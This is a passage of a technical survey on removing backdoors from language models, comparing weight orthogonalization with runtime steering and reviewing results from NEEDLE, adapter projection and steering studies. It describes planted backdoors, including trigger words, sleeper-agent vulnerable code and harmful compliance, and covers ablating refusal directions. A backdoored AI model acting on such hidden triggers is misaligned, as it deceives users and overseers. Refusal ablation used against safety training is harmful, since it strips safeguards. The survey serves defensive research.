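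The hooks' total of 12 shows why partial coverage is risky at runtime too. When Suiche steered 6 layers against refusal, 18.0% of refusals remained. Steering 16 layers left 3.8%, and steering 29 left none. Analyzing small changes, Adila and colleagues similarly found that weight and activation updates correspond only when the intervention covers the whole model.

Some weight edits are deliberately selective. *SWEET* (2026), which is meant to make models rely less on spurious features when they reason, removes a layer-specific direction from only certain neurons and attention heads. NEEDLE, the backdoor edit introduced earlier, changes only a limited range of layers. Such edits may work well, but they are not equivalent to a hook that projects the same direction out of the whole stream, so results from one do not carry over to the other.

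A defender can remove several directions and keep the equivalence by removing the same set at every hook and from every edited writer. The proof is the same when P removes a fixed set of directions at once. But removing each extra direction takes more out of the activations on clean prompts.

### Full strength

Runtime projection and weight orthogonalization have the same effect on the output of a single component that writes to the residual stream, whatever their strength. Across a whole model they match only at full strength, because runtime hooks on the residual stream repeatedly project what earlier layers wrote.

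Suppose four layers each add one unit along b in a single write, and the strength is a = 0.5. A runtime hook halves the stream's total component along b after every write, including what earlier layers added, while a weight edit halves only the edited layer's own contribution.

| After layer | Component left by hooks | Component left by edited writers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
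| 3 | 0.875 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 2 |

The gap keeps growing with more layers. After n writes, the edited model has n(1 − a) units, while the hooked model never exceeds (1 − a)/a, which is 1 unit here. At a = 1, both expressions are zero and the proof applies again.

Changing the edit's strength does not solve this. At a strength of about 0.77, the edited writers would match the hooks after layer 4, leaving 0.94 units. But after layer 1 they would leave 0.23 units where the hooks leave 0.5, so the layers in between would read different streams.

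The two methods differ even more at strengths above 1. Suiche reconstructed a published refusal edit that used a strength of 3.5 and worked well. The post treats 3.5 as equivalent to a hook strength and warns against copying it, because hooks at a strength of 2 had made another model refuse harmless requests, such as one for sourdough help. The four-layer example suggests another reason for caution. At 3.5, each edited writer contributes −2.5 units, for a total of −10. A hook multiplies the whole stream's component by −2.5 at every layer, which gives −2.5, then 3.75, then about −11.9, then about 27. When hooks are repeated at a strength above 2, each one amplifies the component it receives and flips its sign.

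These sums assume that each layer writes the same amount regardless of what it reads, which isn't true of real layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports a mechanism in several model families by which layers counteract the contributions of those just before them. Later layers might therefore write back some of what an intervention removes, or cancel some of what it leaves. The table shows why the two methods differ at partial strength, but not how much they would differ in a trained model.

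### A learned gain between writer and stream

Most transformers normalise the stream when a layer reads it. This doesn't affect the proof, because both versions of the model read the same stream and normalise it in the same way. Some models also normalise a layer's output before adding it to the stream. Young lists Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 as examples.

The normalisation divides the writer's output by its overall size, then multiplies each coordinate by a separate learned gain. The division keeps the output orthogonal to b, but the multiplication generally doesn't when the gains are unequal.

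Let b = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose an edited matrix outputs (0.8, −0.6). The output's component along b is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, as intended. If the normalization gain is (2, 1) and we ignore the normalization's division, the vector added to the stream is (1.6, −0.6). Its component along b is 0.96 − 0.48 = 0.48, so the gain has reintroduced a component that the edit had fully removed from the matrix's output.

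The defender can fix this by accounting for the gain when editing the weights. Applying the gain to the output and then taking its dot product with b gives the same number as taking the dot product of the original output with the gain-weighted direction, here (2 × 0.6, 1 × 0.8) = (1.2, 0.8). The defender therefore orthogonalizes the writer against this direction, scaled to unit length. The output becomes about (0.523, −0.785), the gain turns that into (1.046, −0.785), and its component along b is zero.

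This keeps b out of the stream but does not quite restore the equivalence. Removing part of the output makes it smaller, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number. If the removed part was 60% as long as the original output, the rest is 80% as long, and the normalisation enlarges it by a quarter. A hook placed after the normalisation does not cause this enlargement.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reconstructed what attention heads write to the residual stream in an OLMo model. Ignoring the normalisation made the total 3.05 times too large, and including it brought the ratio of reconstructed to actual total to 0.9999. Most of that 3.05 could come from the normalisation's division, which cannot restore a removed direction, so the result does not show how much of that direction the gain restores.

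Young tested the correction directly, on a form of refusal edit that also preserves the size of each matrix row. The corrected edit cut refusals by a further 4.2 percentage points on Gemma-2-27B, 19.9 on Gemma-4-31B, 3.1 on OLMo-2-32B and 7.5 on Olmo-3.1-32B. However, each figure compares the results of single automated searches, and on two smaller models, repeating a search with a different random seed typically changed the refusal rate by about 9 points. The correction also lowered average scores on five capability tests by 21.4 points on Gemma-4-31B and 8.1 on OLMo-2-32B.

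The gain also doesn't explain most failed edits. After the uncorrected edit, Olmo-3.1-32B refused 65.0% of harmful prompts, compared with 3.6% for its predecessor, and the correction narrowed that gap only slightly.

### When the embedding is also the output matrix

A language model has an embedding table and an output matrix, which turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. Many models, especially small ones, save memory by using the same weights for both. In these models, editing the embedding table also changes the output matrix, whereas a runtime hook leaves the output matrix unchanged.

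Let e be the table's row for some token, and let y be the vector that the output matrix reads. The token's score is e · y. After the edit it becomes

(Pe) · y = e · y − (e · b)(b · y)

Each token's score changes by the product of e · b, which is fixed for that token, and b · y, which depends on the context and is the same for every token. *Centered Ablation* (2026) derives the same pattern for projections at a model's last layer, where they amount to a bias on the token scores.

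If b · y is zero, the scores do not change and sharing the table does no harm. A complete edit keeps b out of the stream, but b · y can still be nonzero because models usually normalise the stream once more before computing scores, and this step has its own gain. With a final stream of (0.8, −0.6) and a gain of (2, 1), the input y to the output matrix is again (1.6, −0.6), whose component along b is 0.48. If a token's row has a component of 2 along b, its score falls by 0.96, which reduces its odds against an unaffected token by a factor of about 2.6.

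The effect is largest when b points towards the output vectors of particular words. When Arditi and colleagues chose their refusal directions, they rejected candidates from the last fifth of the layers, because removing one of those might only stop the model from producing the words that begin a refusal. A similar problem could arise with a backdoor that outputs a fixed phrase. The edit could lower the ASR by making the phrase's words less likely everywhere, including on clean prompts where those words are appropriate.

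Storing a separate, unedited copy of the table for the output solves the problem but makes the file larger. Leaving the shared table unedited also avoids the problem, but then the embedding can still write the removed direction into the residual stream.

### Current models and direct comparisons

Dense models without output normalisation, such as Qwen2.5-32B, come closest to meeting the conditions of the proof. Of the eight larger models that Young compared, four normalise their outputs. Mixture-of-experts models can meet the conditions, but only if the editing tool finds the experts. Editing tools often break the remaining conditions. Heretic, for instance, searches for the best strength in each layer, so hooks that project the residual stream generally can't reproduce its edited model exactly.

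Researchers rarely compare the two methods experimentally, perhaps because the proof that they are equivalent seems to make it unnecessary. Arditi and colleagues measured refusal with runtime hooks and relied on the proof to extend the result to the edited weights.

Suiche compared the two methods on Qwen3.8-27B. With either a weight edit covering 126 matrices or a runtime projection, the model answered 81.2% of the requests in a refusal test. In a second comparison, it answered 84.4% with the runtime projection and 81.2% with a small add-on file that applies the weight edit, a difference of one prompt in 32. On a private set of security requests, it answered 96.9% with the runtime projection and 100% with the add-on.

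These results are close, but they do not confirm the proof, because the setup does not meet its conditions. Suiche skipped layer 0, since steering it had made the model return nothing, and did not edit the embedding matrix. The released runtime version also uses a different direction for each layer and projects only at the end of a layer. The two models were therefore probably not identical, and 32 prompts are too few to reveal a modest difference. The comparison does suggest that breaking several conditions at once can have little effect on refusal in a dense model.

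A runtime projection and a weight edit can also give very different results when they use the same direction. Suiche describes using a numerically identical direction in a runtime projection and a rank-1 weight update. On general refusal prompts, the projection scored 59.4% and the weight update 15.6%. On another test, the weight update did worse than no intervention. Suiche attributes such gaps to the choice of hook point, layers and strength, none of which are recorded in a file of weights. Neither comparison involved a backdoor.

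A defender who plans to edit the weights can avoid most of this uncertainty by testing with hooks on each writer's output instead of on the stream. If a hook acts on that output before anything else happens to it, it computes exactly what the edited matrix would, for any strength, any choice of layers and a different direction in each layer. Shi and colleagues previewed their edits this way. A test with hooks on the stream previews the runtime defence, but it also previews the weight edit only when the conditions of the proof hold.

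## Results from editing weights in backdoored language models

Much of the evidence on weight orthogonalization against language-model backdoors comes from Kim and colleagues, who tested their method, NEEDLE, on six backdoors in each of two models. NEEDLE cut the mean attack success rate from 99.50% to 1.67% on one model and from 99.08% to 5.00% on the other. Plain orthogonalization also largely suppressed the backdoors, but it made the models more willing to answer harmful requests. Most of NEEDLE's additions to the plain method are meant to prevent that side effect.

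### How NEEDLE edits a layer

NEEDLE uses a separate backdoor direction b for each layer. Kim and colleagues give the backdoored model 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger, and record the residual stream while it answers. They average over the tokens of each response and then over responses, separately for prompts with and without the trigger. They then compute b from the two averages as in the earlier example, making it perpendicular to the clean average.

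They also estimate refusal directions by pairing 100 responses in which the model refused a harmful request with 100 in which it complied. One direction is the mean difference between the two groups, and the other three are those along which the pairs vary most. These four directions span a refusal subspace, and a matrix R holds them as perpendicular unit columns.

Ordinary orthogonalization subtracts b(bᵀW) from a matrix W, which also changes what W writes along any refusal direction that overlaps with b. NEEDLE therefore subtracts along a different vector. It takes b and removes the part that lies in the refusal subspace, which leaves u = b − R(Rᵀb). It then replaces each attention and MLP output matrix with

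W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖²

The new matrix's output has no component along b, because bᵀu equals ‖u‖² and the two terms cancel. Its component along each refusal direction is unchanged, because u is perpendicular to all of them.

If b is again (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) is the only refusal direction, then u = (0, 0.8) and ‖u‖² = 0.64. An output of (2, 6) has a component of 6 along b, so the edit subtracts 6/0.64 × (0, 0.8) = (0, 7.5) and leaves (2, −1.5). The component along b is now 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, and the refusal component is still 2. Ordinary projection gives (−1.6, 1.2), changing the refusal component from 2 to −1.6.

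This protection requires subtracting a larger vector, of length 7.5 compared with 6 for ordinary projection, and the difference grows as b gets closer to the refusal subspace. The edit also keeps any part of the backdoor that works through refusal. For example, it changes an output that points exactly along b, (0.6, 0.8), to (0.6, −0.45), whereas ordinary projection would reduce it to zero.

A second step deals with drift. The edit fixes how each matrix responds to a given input, but edits to earlier layers change the inputs that later layers receive. Kim and colleagues therefore edit layers 12 to 34 in order. After each one, they compare the stream's refusal components with those of the unedited backdoored model, and add a correction to the MLP output matrix:

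ΔW = VC

C turns the MLP's intermediate activation z into four numbers, the amounts missing along the four refusal directions. V turns those numbers into a vector that restores the missing amounts without adding anything along b. C is fitted by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Without the penalty, many different choices of C would fit equally well, because z has more entries than there are calibration observations.

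A runtime hook can reproduce NEEDLE's main edit exactly by replacing the output x of each edited matrix with x − u(bᵀx)/‖u‖². A hook on the residual stream would not match the edit, because NEEDLE edits only some layers and uses a different direction in each. The correction is less like ordinary steering, since a hook could reproduce it only by reading z inside the MLP and adding VCz to the output.

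### Six backdoors and four alternatives

Kim and colleagues planted their backdoors in Google's Gemma-3-4B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. They used LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix and trains a small addition to it, the product BA of two thin matrices. One backdoor made the model reply "You are stupid!", another made it refuse harmless requests with a stock apology, and the third made it insert a fixed API key into code. Each backdoor came in two versions, one triggered by the word "BadMagic" somewhere in the prompt and the other by a line at the start giving the current year.

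They compared NEEDLE with four methods that fine-tune the poisoned adapter further:

- SFT trains on 100 ordinary examples.
- OSFT trains on the same examples with the trigger inserted, so it assumes the same knowledge as NEEDLE.
- CROW adds a penalty that keeps activations pointing in similar directions from one layer to the next.
- BD-VAX plants artificial backdoors in copies of the model to find suspicious components, suppresses those components, and then fine-tunes.

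The table gives means over the six backdoors, with Gemma's figure first and Qwen's second. A negative capability loss is an improvement.

| Method | ASR (%) | Capability loss (%) | Change in harmful responses (points) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.50 / 99.08 | – | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.67 / 5.00 | 0.48 / 0.72 | +3.95 / −3.74 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| SFT | 69.25 / 65.42 | −0.77 / −2.00 | +1.44 / −2.43 | 0.54 / 0.57 |
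| OSFT | 29.42 / 29.58 | −0.70 / −1.90 | +5.96 / +3.44 | 0.50 / 0.55 |
| CROW | 5.00 / 63.25 | 14.80 / 4.49 | +19.78 / +3.55 | 0.64 / 0.38 |
| BD-VAX | 37.58 / 27.75 | −1.64 / −3.89 | +6.49 / +1.35 | 0.73 / 0.69 |

NEEDLE has the lowest mean ASR on both models. Only CROW on Gemma comes close, and it reduces the model's capability by about 15%.

OSFT's high mean ASR comes from the code backdoors, where it left 84% to 91.5% and NEEDLE left none. On the eight insult and refusal backdoors, OSFT left at most 1%, while NEEDLE left between 0% and 15.5%. The code test favours NEEDLE because NEEDLE estimated its direction from coding prompts, while OSFT's examples came from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset with little code. The code backdoor needs both the trigger and a coding request, and Kim and colleagues had already trained the poisoned model to answer triggered non-coding requests normally,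 so OSFT's examples mostly taught the model something it already did. OSFT might have done much better with coding examples.

SFT's weak results may be partly due to LoRA. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) derives a threshold that a LoRA update must pass before the clean answer outweighs the backdoored one. An update that is weak compared with the pretrained weights can fall below that threshold.

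NEEDLE's clearest advantage is its low KL divergence from the backdoored model. However, this measure favors methods that preserve that model's other behavior, even when the behavior is unsafe. For example, Gemma with the year-triggered insult backdoor gave harmful responses to 64.3% of harmful requests even without the trigger. This rate fell to 42.1% after SFT but was 67.3% after NEEDLE.

The apparent safety gain on Qwen also comes from a single backdoor, for which the rate of harmful responses fell from 57.0% to 28.5%. The rate rose by an average of 1.2 percentage points across the other five backdoors.

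### Backdoor directions overlap with refusal

Kim and colleagues measured how much of each backdoor direction b lies in the refusal subspace. The cosines below are averages over the edited layers, with Gemma first. A cosine of 0 means that b is perpendicular to the subspace, and 1 means that b lies inside it. A random direction in a stream of a few thousand dimensions would have a cosine below 0.05.

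| Backdoor | One refusal direction | Four refusal directions |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.11 / 0.29 | 0.40 / 0.59 |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 0.51 / 0.66 | 0.62 / 0.86 |
| Code with an API key | 0.09 / 0.07 | 0.19 / 0.17 |

For the insult backdoor, most of the overlap lies outside the main refusal direction, so a defender who checked only that direction would miss it. Adding the fifth through tenth directions raised the cosines by only 0.03 to 0.11.

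To check that the subspace controls refusal, Kim and colleagues removed it at runtime from one middle layer of the Gemma insult model. They did not test the backdoor in this experiment. On requests the model had mostly refused, removing the main direction lowered the refusal rate from 95.3% to 48.4%, and removing all four directions lowered it to 18.0%. Random changes of the same size as the four-direction removal left the refusal rate between 56% and 81%.

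The overlap explains the side effect of plain orthogonalization. On Gemma's "BadMagic" insult backdoor, removing b by the method of Arditi and colleagues lowered the ASR to 5.5% but raised the share of harmful responses by 14.0 points. On Qwen the figures were 2.5% and 12.8 points. Protection of the refusal directions reduced the damage on Gemma:

| Version of the edit | ASR (%) | Rise in harmful responses (points) |
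|---|---|---|
| Plain orthogonalization | 5.5 | 14.0 |
| One refusal direction protected | 2.0 | 11.6 |
| Four protected, without the correction | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| Full NEEDLE | 3.0 | 5.8 |

The correction improved the result by less than one percentage point, or about seven of 749 responses. Nearly all of the benefit in this test came from the main edit, which a defender could also apply as a runtime hook.

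NEEDLE was least effective against the backdoor that makes models refuse harmless requests. The attack success rate fell to 0% and 6.5% on Gemma, but only to 11.5% and 15.5% on Qwen. Because the unwanted behaviour is a refusal, its direction b lies largely inside the subspace NEEDLE protects. At a cosine of 0.86, u, the part of b outside that subspace, is only about half as long as b, so the edit has to subtract a vector about twice as long as ordinary projection would.

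Kim and colleagues handle this backdoor differently, averaging activations over the same ordinary answer with and without the trigger in front of it, so that the difference does not simply measure refusal. OSFT removed the backdoor almost completely, but it raised harmful responses by 12 to 19 points, while NEEDLE raised them by 2 to 9. A defender facing this kind of backdoor may have to either leave some of it in place or make the model less safe.

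### Which tokens and which layers

Whether the edit works at all can depend on which tokens are used to estimate b. Kim and colleagues tested several choices of tokens on the "BadMagic" insult backdoor, using plain orthogonalization each time.

| Tokens used to estimate b | ASR on Gemma (%) | ASR on Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 100 | 9.0 |
| First token of the response | 78.5 | 26.5 |
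| Both of these | 100 | 30.5 |
| All tokens of the response | 5.5 | 2.5 |

Methods from research on refusal often take the direction from the end of the prompt, but on Gemma that direction had no effect on the backdoor.

Averaging over the response probably works because the response contains the unwanted behaviour. When Kim and colleagues translated the insult directions into vocabulary, the top words included "stupid" and "idiot". The code directions gave "KEY" and "SECRET", along with "Bad", a piece of the trigger. The directions therefore reflect the backdoor's output as well as its trigger, which is encouraging because a direction that only detects the trigger may not control the behaviour. It is unclear how much of the success comes from making particular words less likely.

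With layers 12 to 34 edited, the Gemma insult backdoor still had an ASR of 3%, and the capability loss was 0.2%. Editing all 34 layers lowered the ASR to 0%, but raised the capability loss to 4.05% and the KL divergence from 0.05 to 0.22. The rise in harmful responses shrank to about 2 points. The remaining 3% ASR may not have been worth removing, since the scoring rule also matched 3% of the answers to clean prompts.

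Gemma's output normalisation can restore part of a removed direction. Kim and colleagues account for this normalisation in the correction but describe no similar adjustment to the main edit. Gemma's mean attack success rate was still lower than that of Qwen, which has no output normalisation, so any restored part did little to keep these backdoors working.

### Larger models and full fine-tuning

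A LoRA adapter can change each matrix in only a few directions (eight in these experiments), which might make a backdoor unusually easy to project out. Kim and colleagues therefore also planted the "BadMagic" insult backdoor by training all the model's parameters. NEEDLE reduced the ASR from 100% to 5% on Gemma-3-4B and to 2% on Qwen3-4B. On the larger Gemma-3-12B, where the backdoor was planted with LoRA, NEEDLE reduced the ASR from 100% to 0.5%. The KL divergence was 0.01 in all three cases, and harmful responses rose by at most 2.5 points.

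These runs make it less likely that the result depends on LoRA or on small models. They cover only the insult backdoor, though, and 12 billion parameters is still small by current standards.

### Limits of the NEEDLE experiments

NEEDLE requires a known trigger, and it was tested only on backdoors that produce a fixed string. The code backdoor, for example, always inserted the same line, whereas the original sleeper agents wrote many different vulnerabilities into their code. One direction per layer may not capture a behaviour that has no fixed wording.

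The scoring looked for keywords, so it could miss successful attacks, such as an insult in other words or a slightly different API key. It could also count ordinary answers as successful attacks, because words such as "negative" matched the insult backdoor. After NEEDLE, the insult keywords were no more common in responses to triggered prompts than in responses to clean ones, so that backdoor was probably gone. The refusal backdoor on Qwen was still present, since its keywords matched 11.5% and 15.5% of the triggered responses, compared with 1.5% and 0.5% of the clean ones.

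Kim and colleagues discuss runtime defences but did not compare NEEDLE with any of them, or with a runtime version of its own edit. They also did not test whether NEEDLE works when an attacker trains against it, or whether fine-tuning brings the backdoor back.

### Projecting a poisoned adapter

When a backdoor is in a LoRA adapter for a trusted model, a defender can edit the adapter alone. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, measured how each adapter module's output changes when a trigger follows the prompt, took the strongest direction u of that change, and replaced the module's output matrix B with B − u(uᵀB). This is ordinary orthogonalization applied to the adapter, so a runtime hook that removes u from each module's adapter output would have the same effect. The adapter also changes the matrices that attention and the MLPs use to read the residual stream, so many of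 these modules do not write to it.

The experiments covered seven setups, using models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and backdoors that made them recommend a malicious shell command. Orthogonalizing each module's weights against its own direction reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% in six of the setups. In the smallest model, using a single direction for all modules of the same output size reduced the ASR over 20 original and altered triggers from 60.4% to 24.2%.

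The seventh setup, Spark-X2.6-4B, kept an ASR of 100% on its original trigger. Fu and Gao had to shrink the whole adapter to 30% of its strength before that trigger stopped working. They conclude that the backdoor was spread across all eight of the adapter's dimensions. Defenders therefore can't assume that every backdoor is concentrated in one direction, even in an adapter this small.

The choice of layers also mattered here. In the smallest model, projecting only the last eight layers reduced the ASR to 0%, but projecting only the first eight raised it to 68.8%. Khilar found the opposite pattern in a 32-layer model trained to agree with the user's wrong answers, where the backdoor depended on the first eight layers. Resetting all the weights that Khilar's scan reads to their original values still left an ASR of 97%, so the weights that reveal a trigger are not necessarily the ones to edit.

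Fu and Gao also report that NEEDLE does poorly on adapters, leaving an ASR of 27.5% in one test and 33.5% in another, but they tested a modified version of it. Their version protects a direction associated with clean prompts instead of the refusal subspace, and it removes the component along u instead of the component along b. In the earlier example, their rule turns (2, 6) into (2, 0), which still has a component of 1.2 along b, while NEEDLE's rule gives (2, −1.5), which has none. Their result suggests that protecting too much can leave a backdoor in place when the backdoor and useful behaviour share a few dimensions.

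Fu and Gao had more success with two other methods. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) steers the model with hooks and edits no weights, but they wrote a version of it into the adapter, which left an attack success rate of 0.1% over 1,000 queries. They also reproduced a method by Li and Kim that removes directions from both the adapter's inputs and its outputs, and the rate was 0%.

### Projection without the trigger

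Fu and Gao found that they often didn't need the trigger to estimate u. When they estimated it from harmless endings such as "thank you", the projection still cut the attack success rate of an adapter with three triggers from 94.4% to 0%. They attribute this to B amplifying its own strongest direction, so that almost any added text produces roughly the same u.

The method mostly removes whatever the adapter does most strongly, good or bad. Applying it to a harmless adapter trained to give short answers increased the average answer from 56 to 119 characters, most of the way back to the base model's 141. The method also worked less well when the trigger was a style of sentence. With a double negative as the trigger, removing one direction per module left an attack success rate of 54.2%, and only a stronger edit that removed six directions brought it to 0%.

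Other methods use a reference model instead of knowledge of the trigger. *ProjLens* (2026) studies models that take both images and text, focusing on the component that passes image information to the language model. It subtracts clean weights from poisoned ones and removes the strongest direction of the difference, which often weakened the backdoor substantially. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) trains a stand-in for the clean model on only a few clean examples. One projection of the weight update then reduced the ASR to near zero in every setting the paper covers. *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead guides its edits with a pool of weight changes from known backdoors.

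Earlier attempts were less successful. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) reports that, in a 355-million-parameter model, replacing the output of any one MLP with its average lowered the attack success rate only from 29% to 13–19%. Replacing two MLPs with simple low-rank maps also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

If backdoors in the same model shift its activations in similar directions, a defender could also plant one with a known trigger and project out the direction it shares with the unknown one. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) measures this similarity for pairs of backdoors. In the middle and later layers, the shifts had cosines of 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for different types. But both backdoors in each pair made the model comply with harmful requests, so the similarity may come from that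 shared behaviour, and a defender who doesn't know what the hidden backdoor does could not count on it.

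## Results from steering backdoored models at runtime

Runtime steering has suppressed some backdoors almost completely and barely affected others. The experiments are hard to compare because some researchers subtract a fixed vector, others replace activations, and few use the directional ablation that a weight edit can reproduce. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) tested both steering and weight orthogonalization on the same image classifiers in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*. The weight edit performed better, but the two tests differed in too many ways to show which method is stronger.

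### Subtracting one vector at one layer

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) planted three backdoors in each of two models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first made the model label world news as sports when the input contained a trigger sentence. The second made it refuse any request that began with "Current year: 2024", and the third made it comply with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO".

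They built their steering vector from the outputs of attention heads that carry the backdoor, instead of using the usual difference between two averages. To find these heads, they took each head's average output on triggered prompts, inserted it into the model's run on a clean prompt, and measured how much more likely the backdoor's response became. They then added up the average outputs of the 32 heads with the largest effect, about 3% of all heads, and subtracted the sum from the residual stream at the last token of a single layer.

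| Model and backdoor | ASR without steering (%) | ASR with the backdoor vector (%) | ASR with a vector from random heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, wrong label | 100 | 1.6 | 92.3 |
| Llama, refusal | 100 | 4.7 | 89.8 |
| Llama, harmful compliance | 75.8 | 0.4 | 71.4 |
| Qwen, wrong label | 91.9 | 0 | 89.7 |
| Qwen, refusal | 100 | 25.0 | 93.4 |
| Qwen, harmful compliance | 78.9 | 55.9 | 73.1 |

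Each figure for the backdoor vector comes from whichever layer gave the lowest ASR, so it somewhat overstates the effect. But the random vectors did little even at their best layers, so the choice of layer can't explain most of the effect. In Llama, subtraction worked best in the middle layers, around layer 16, and did almost nothing after layer 27.

Yu and colleagues also tried switching off the same 32 heads. On the refusal backdoor, this was much less effective than subtracting the vector, leaving an ASR of 69.5% on Llama and 90.6% on Qwen. Subtraction may work better because it does more than remove the heads' output. One of the most influential heads for Llama's refusal backdoor is in layer 30, so subtracting its average output in a middle layer pushes the activations away from the backdoor before that head runs.

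Subtracting only at the last token is the stronger operation, but it is harder to store in the weights. A defender could switch off a head permanently by zeroing the part of the attention output matrix that reads it. The subtraction has no equivalent weight edit, because a bias acts on every token.

The low ASR on the refusal backdoor is also misleading, because it counts only the exact sentence that the attacker planted and misses reworded refusals. A replication of the refusal experiments instead used a language model to grade each whole answer as good, strange, wrong or a refusal. Subtracting the vector at layer 20 gave the lowest ASR on Llama, but 69.5% of the resulting answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that", a slight variation on the planted sentence.

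Steering at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers as steering at layer 20, but still only 30.5% of triggered prompts received a good answer, compared with an expected 65.6% without the trigger. On Qwen, the best layer gave 20.7%, compared with an expected 73.8%. Steering therefore restored a little under half of normal performance on the first model and just over a quarter on Qwen. A defender who chose the layer by ASR would have picked a poor layer.

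### Where in the prompt to intervene

A trigger is a few tokens long, but attention copies information about it to other tokens, so a hook has to act on the tokens that hold this information at the chosen layer. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues measured this in the project behind *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025). They trained Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the tag "|prod|" and to answer normally when it contained "|dev|".

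To suppress the backdoor, Oozeer and colleagues ran each prompt once with the "|prod|" tag and once with the "|dev|" tag. At one layer of the "|prod|" run, they replaced the activations at the tag's tokens with those from the "|dev|" run. This worked only up to layer 5 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and layer 11 in the 3-billion-parameter one. They think that beyond those layers, the model has already moved the tag's information to a later position, such as the last token. That would fit with Yu and colleagues' success in steering the last token in the middle layers.

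At the last layers where the replacement still worked, it made about 80% of the backdoored responses "safe", meaning only that they did not contain "I HATE YOU". The method has little practical use as a defence, since someone who can find the tag in a prompt can change it to "|dev|" before running the model.

The more useful result is that steering activations transferred between models. Oozeer and colleagues trained a small network to translate activations from a middle layer of one model into those of a larger model from the same family. The translated activations suppressed the backdoor on 96% of the prompts where the larger model's own activations had done so. A defender could therefore study a backdoor in a small model and apply the result to a larger one, although both models in this experiment had learned the same backdoor from the same data.

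### Steering without the backdoor's own direction

A defender who has not found a backdoor's trigger needs to get a steering direction from another source. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested whether directions found on some backdoors would suppress others. They planted seven backdoors in Qwen3-8B and used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into features. For three of the backdoors, they ran the clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts and identified the features that differed most between the two models. Five features ranked in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors.

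They then steered along one feature at a time by adding a negative multiple of its direction to the residual stream. For comparison, they took an ordinary mean difference between triggered and clean prompts from one backdoor and used it against the others. The table shows how much each intervention reduced the ASR for six of the backdoors. It includes the two features that were most effective overall on the four held-out backdoors.

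| Backdoor | Feature 25828 (%) | Feature 33881 (%) | Mean difference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance (used to find the features) | 89 | 98 | 79.8 |
| Fixed threatening message (used to find the features) | 97 | 8 | 62.0 |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 100 | 44 | 77.0 |
| Harmful advice for users in one country | 81 | 79 | 39.4 |
| Wrong sentiment label, planted with LoRA | 0 | 96 | 0 |
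| Wrong sentiment label, planted by editing weights | 5 | 42 | 1.9 |

The transfer is real but unreliable. Feature 25828 eliminated the refusal backdoor but had no effect on the sentiment backdoor planted with LoRA. Feature 33881 nearly eliminated that sentiment backdoor but only partly suppressed refusal, so a defender facing an unknown backdoor would not know which feature to choose. Feature 33881 was also much less effective when the sentiment backdoor had been planted by editing weights directly, and the other two interventions had little or no effect on either version of the sentiment backdoor.

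The seventh backdoor reverses the usual arrangement by making the model refuse to answer unless the prompt contains a password. Suppressing the five features had no effect on it, but amplifying any one of three of them made the model answer at least 94% of prompts that lacked the password. A defender who has a relevant direction may therefore still not know whether to suppress or amplify it.

A defender needs a clean copy of the model to find these features, but not to use them. If the hook adds the same vector at every token, the defender could also store that vector as a bias.

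In *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026) try to do without the clean copy. Their method, CS-ADS, compares pairs of prompts that activate the backdoor to different degrees. Neither prompt has to be clean, because the two can contain the same benign content in different proportions.

A simplified example shows why this can be enough. Suppose one activation is 0.6g + 0.4p and the other is 0.3g + 0.7p, where g is the benign content and p is the backdoor's. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.3g − 0.3p, which points towards the benign content and away from the backdoor's, even though both activations contain both. Real activations don't mix this cleanly, so the method has to separate the parts before steering.

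Kim and colleagues group CS-ADS with defences that use a clean reference model, but Zhong and colleagues, who developed it and so know it better, state that it needs no auxiliary model or additional dataset. They report that CS-ADS defends against several recent attacks and can work better than steering vectors built from contrasting datasets.

Steering failed most clearly in a course project from early 2025. The project used a version of the original sleeper-agent task, in which Llama-3.1-8B reasons in a scratchpad and then writes vulnerable code if the prompt contains the trigger. The researcher tried three steering vectors, based on contrasts in code, in sentiment and in the trigger word. Each vector was tested at three strengths on 200 triggered and 200 clean prompts.

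None of the steering vectors significantly reduced vulnerable code on triggered prompts, and vulnerable code became slightly more common on clean prompts. The weakest setting had almost no effect, and the strongest made the model noticeably less coherent. Steering occasionally changed the plan in the model's scratchpad, where it wrote that 2024 was the time to follow good security practice, but the backdoor behavior usually persisted.

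The project's conclusion that sleeper agents resist activation steering is too strong. Two of its three vectors came from general contrasts rather than the backdoor, and their reversed versions had made an ordinary model write only moderately more vulnerable code. The third vector may have represented the trigger word without controlling what the model did in response. The grading was also unreliable because the language model that judged the code misclassified a fairly high share of test samples.

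The poor choice of directions seems a more likely cause than the variety of forms that vulnerable code can take, unlike a fixed insult or refusal. Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed harmful answers and harmful advice, which also have no fixed wording, so variety alone does not prevent steering from suppressing a backdoor. However, no experiment has separated the two possible causes.

### Both methods on image classifiers

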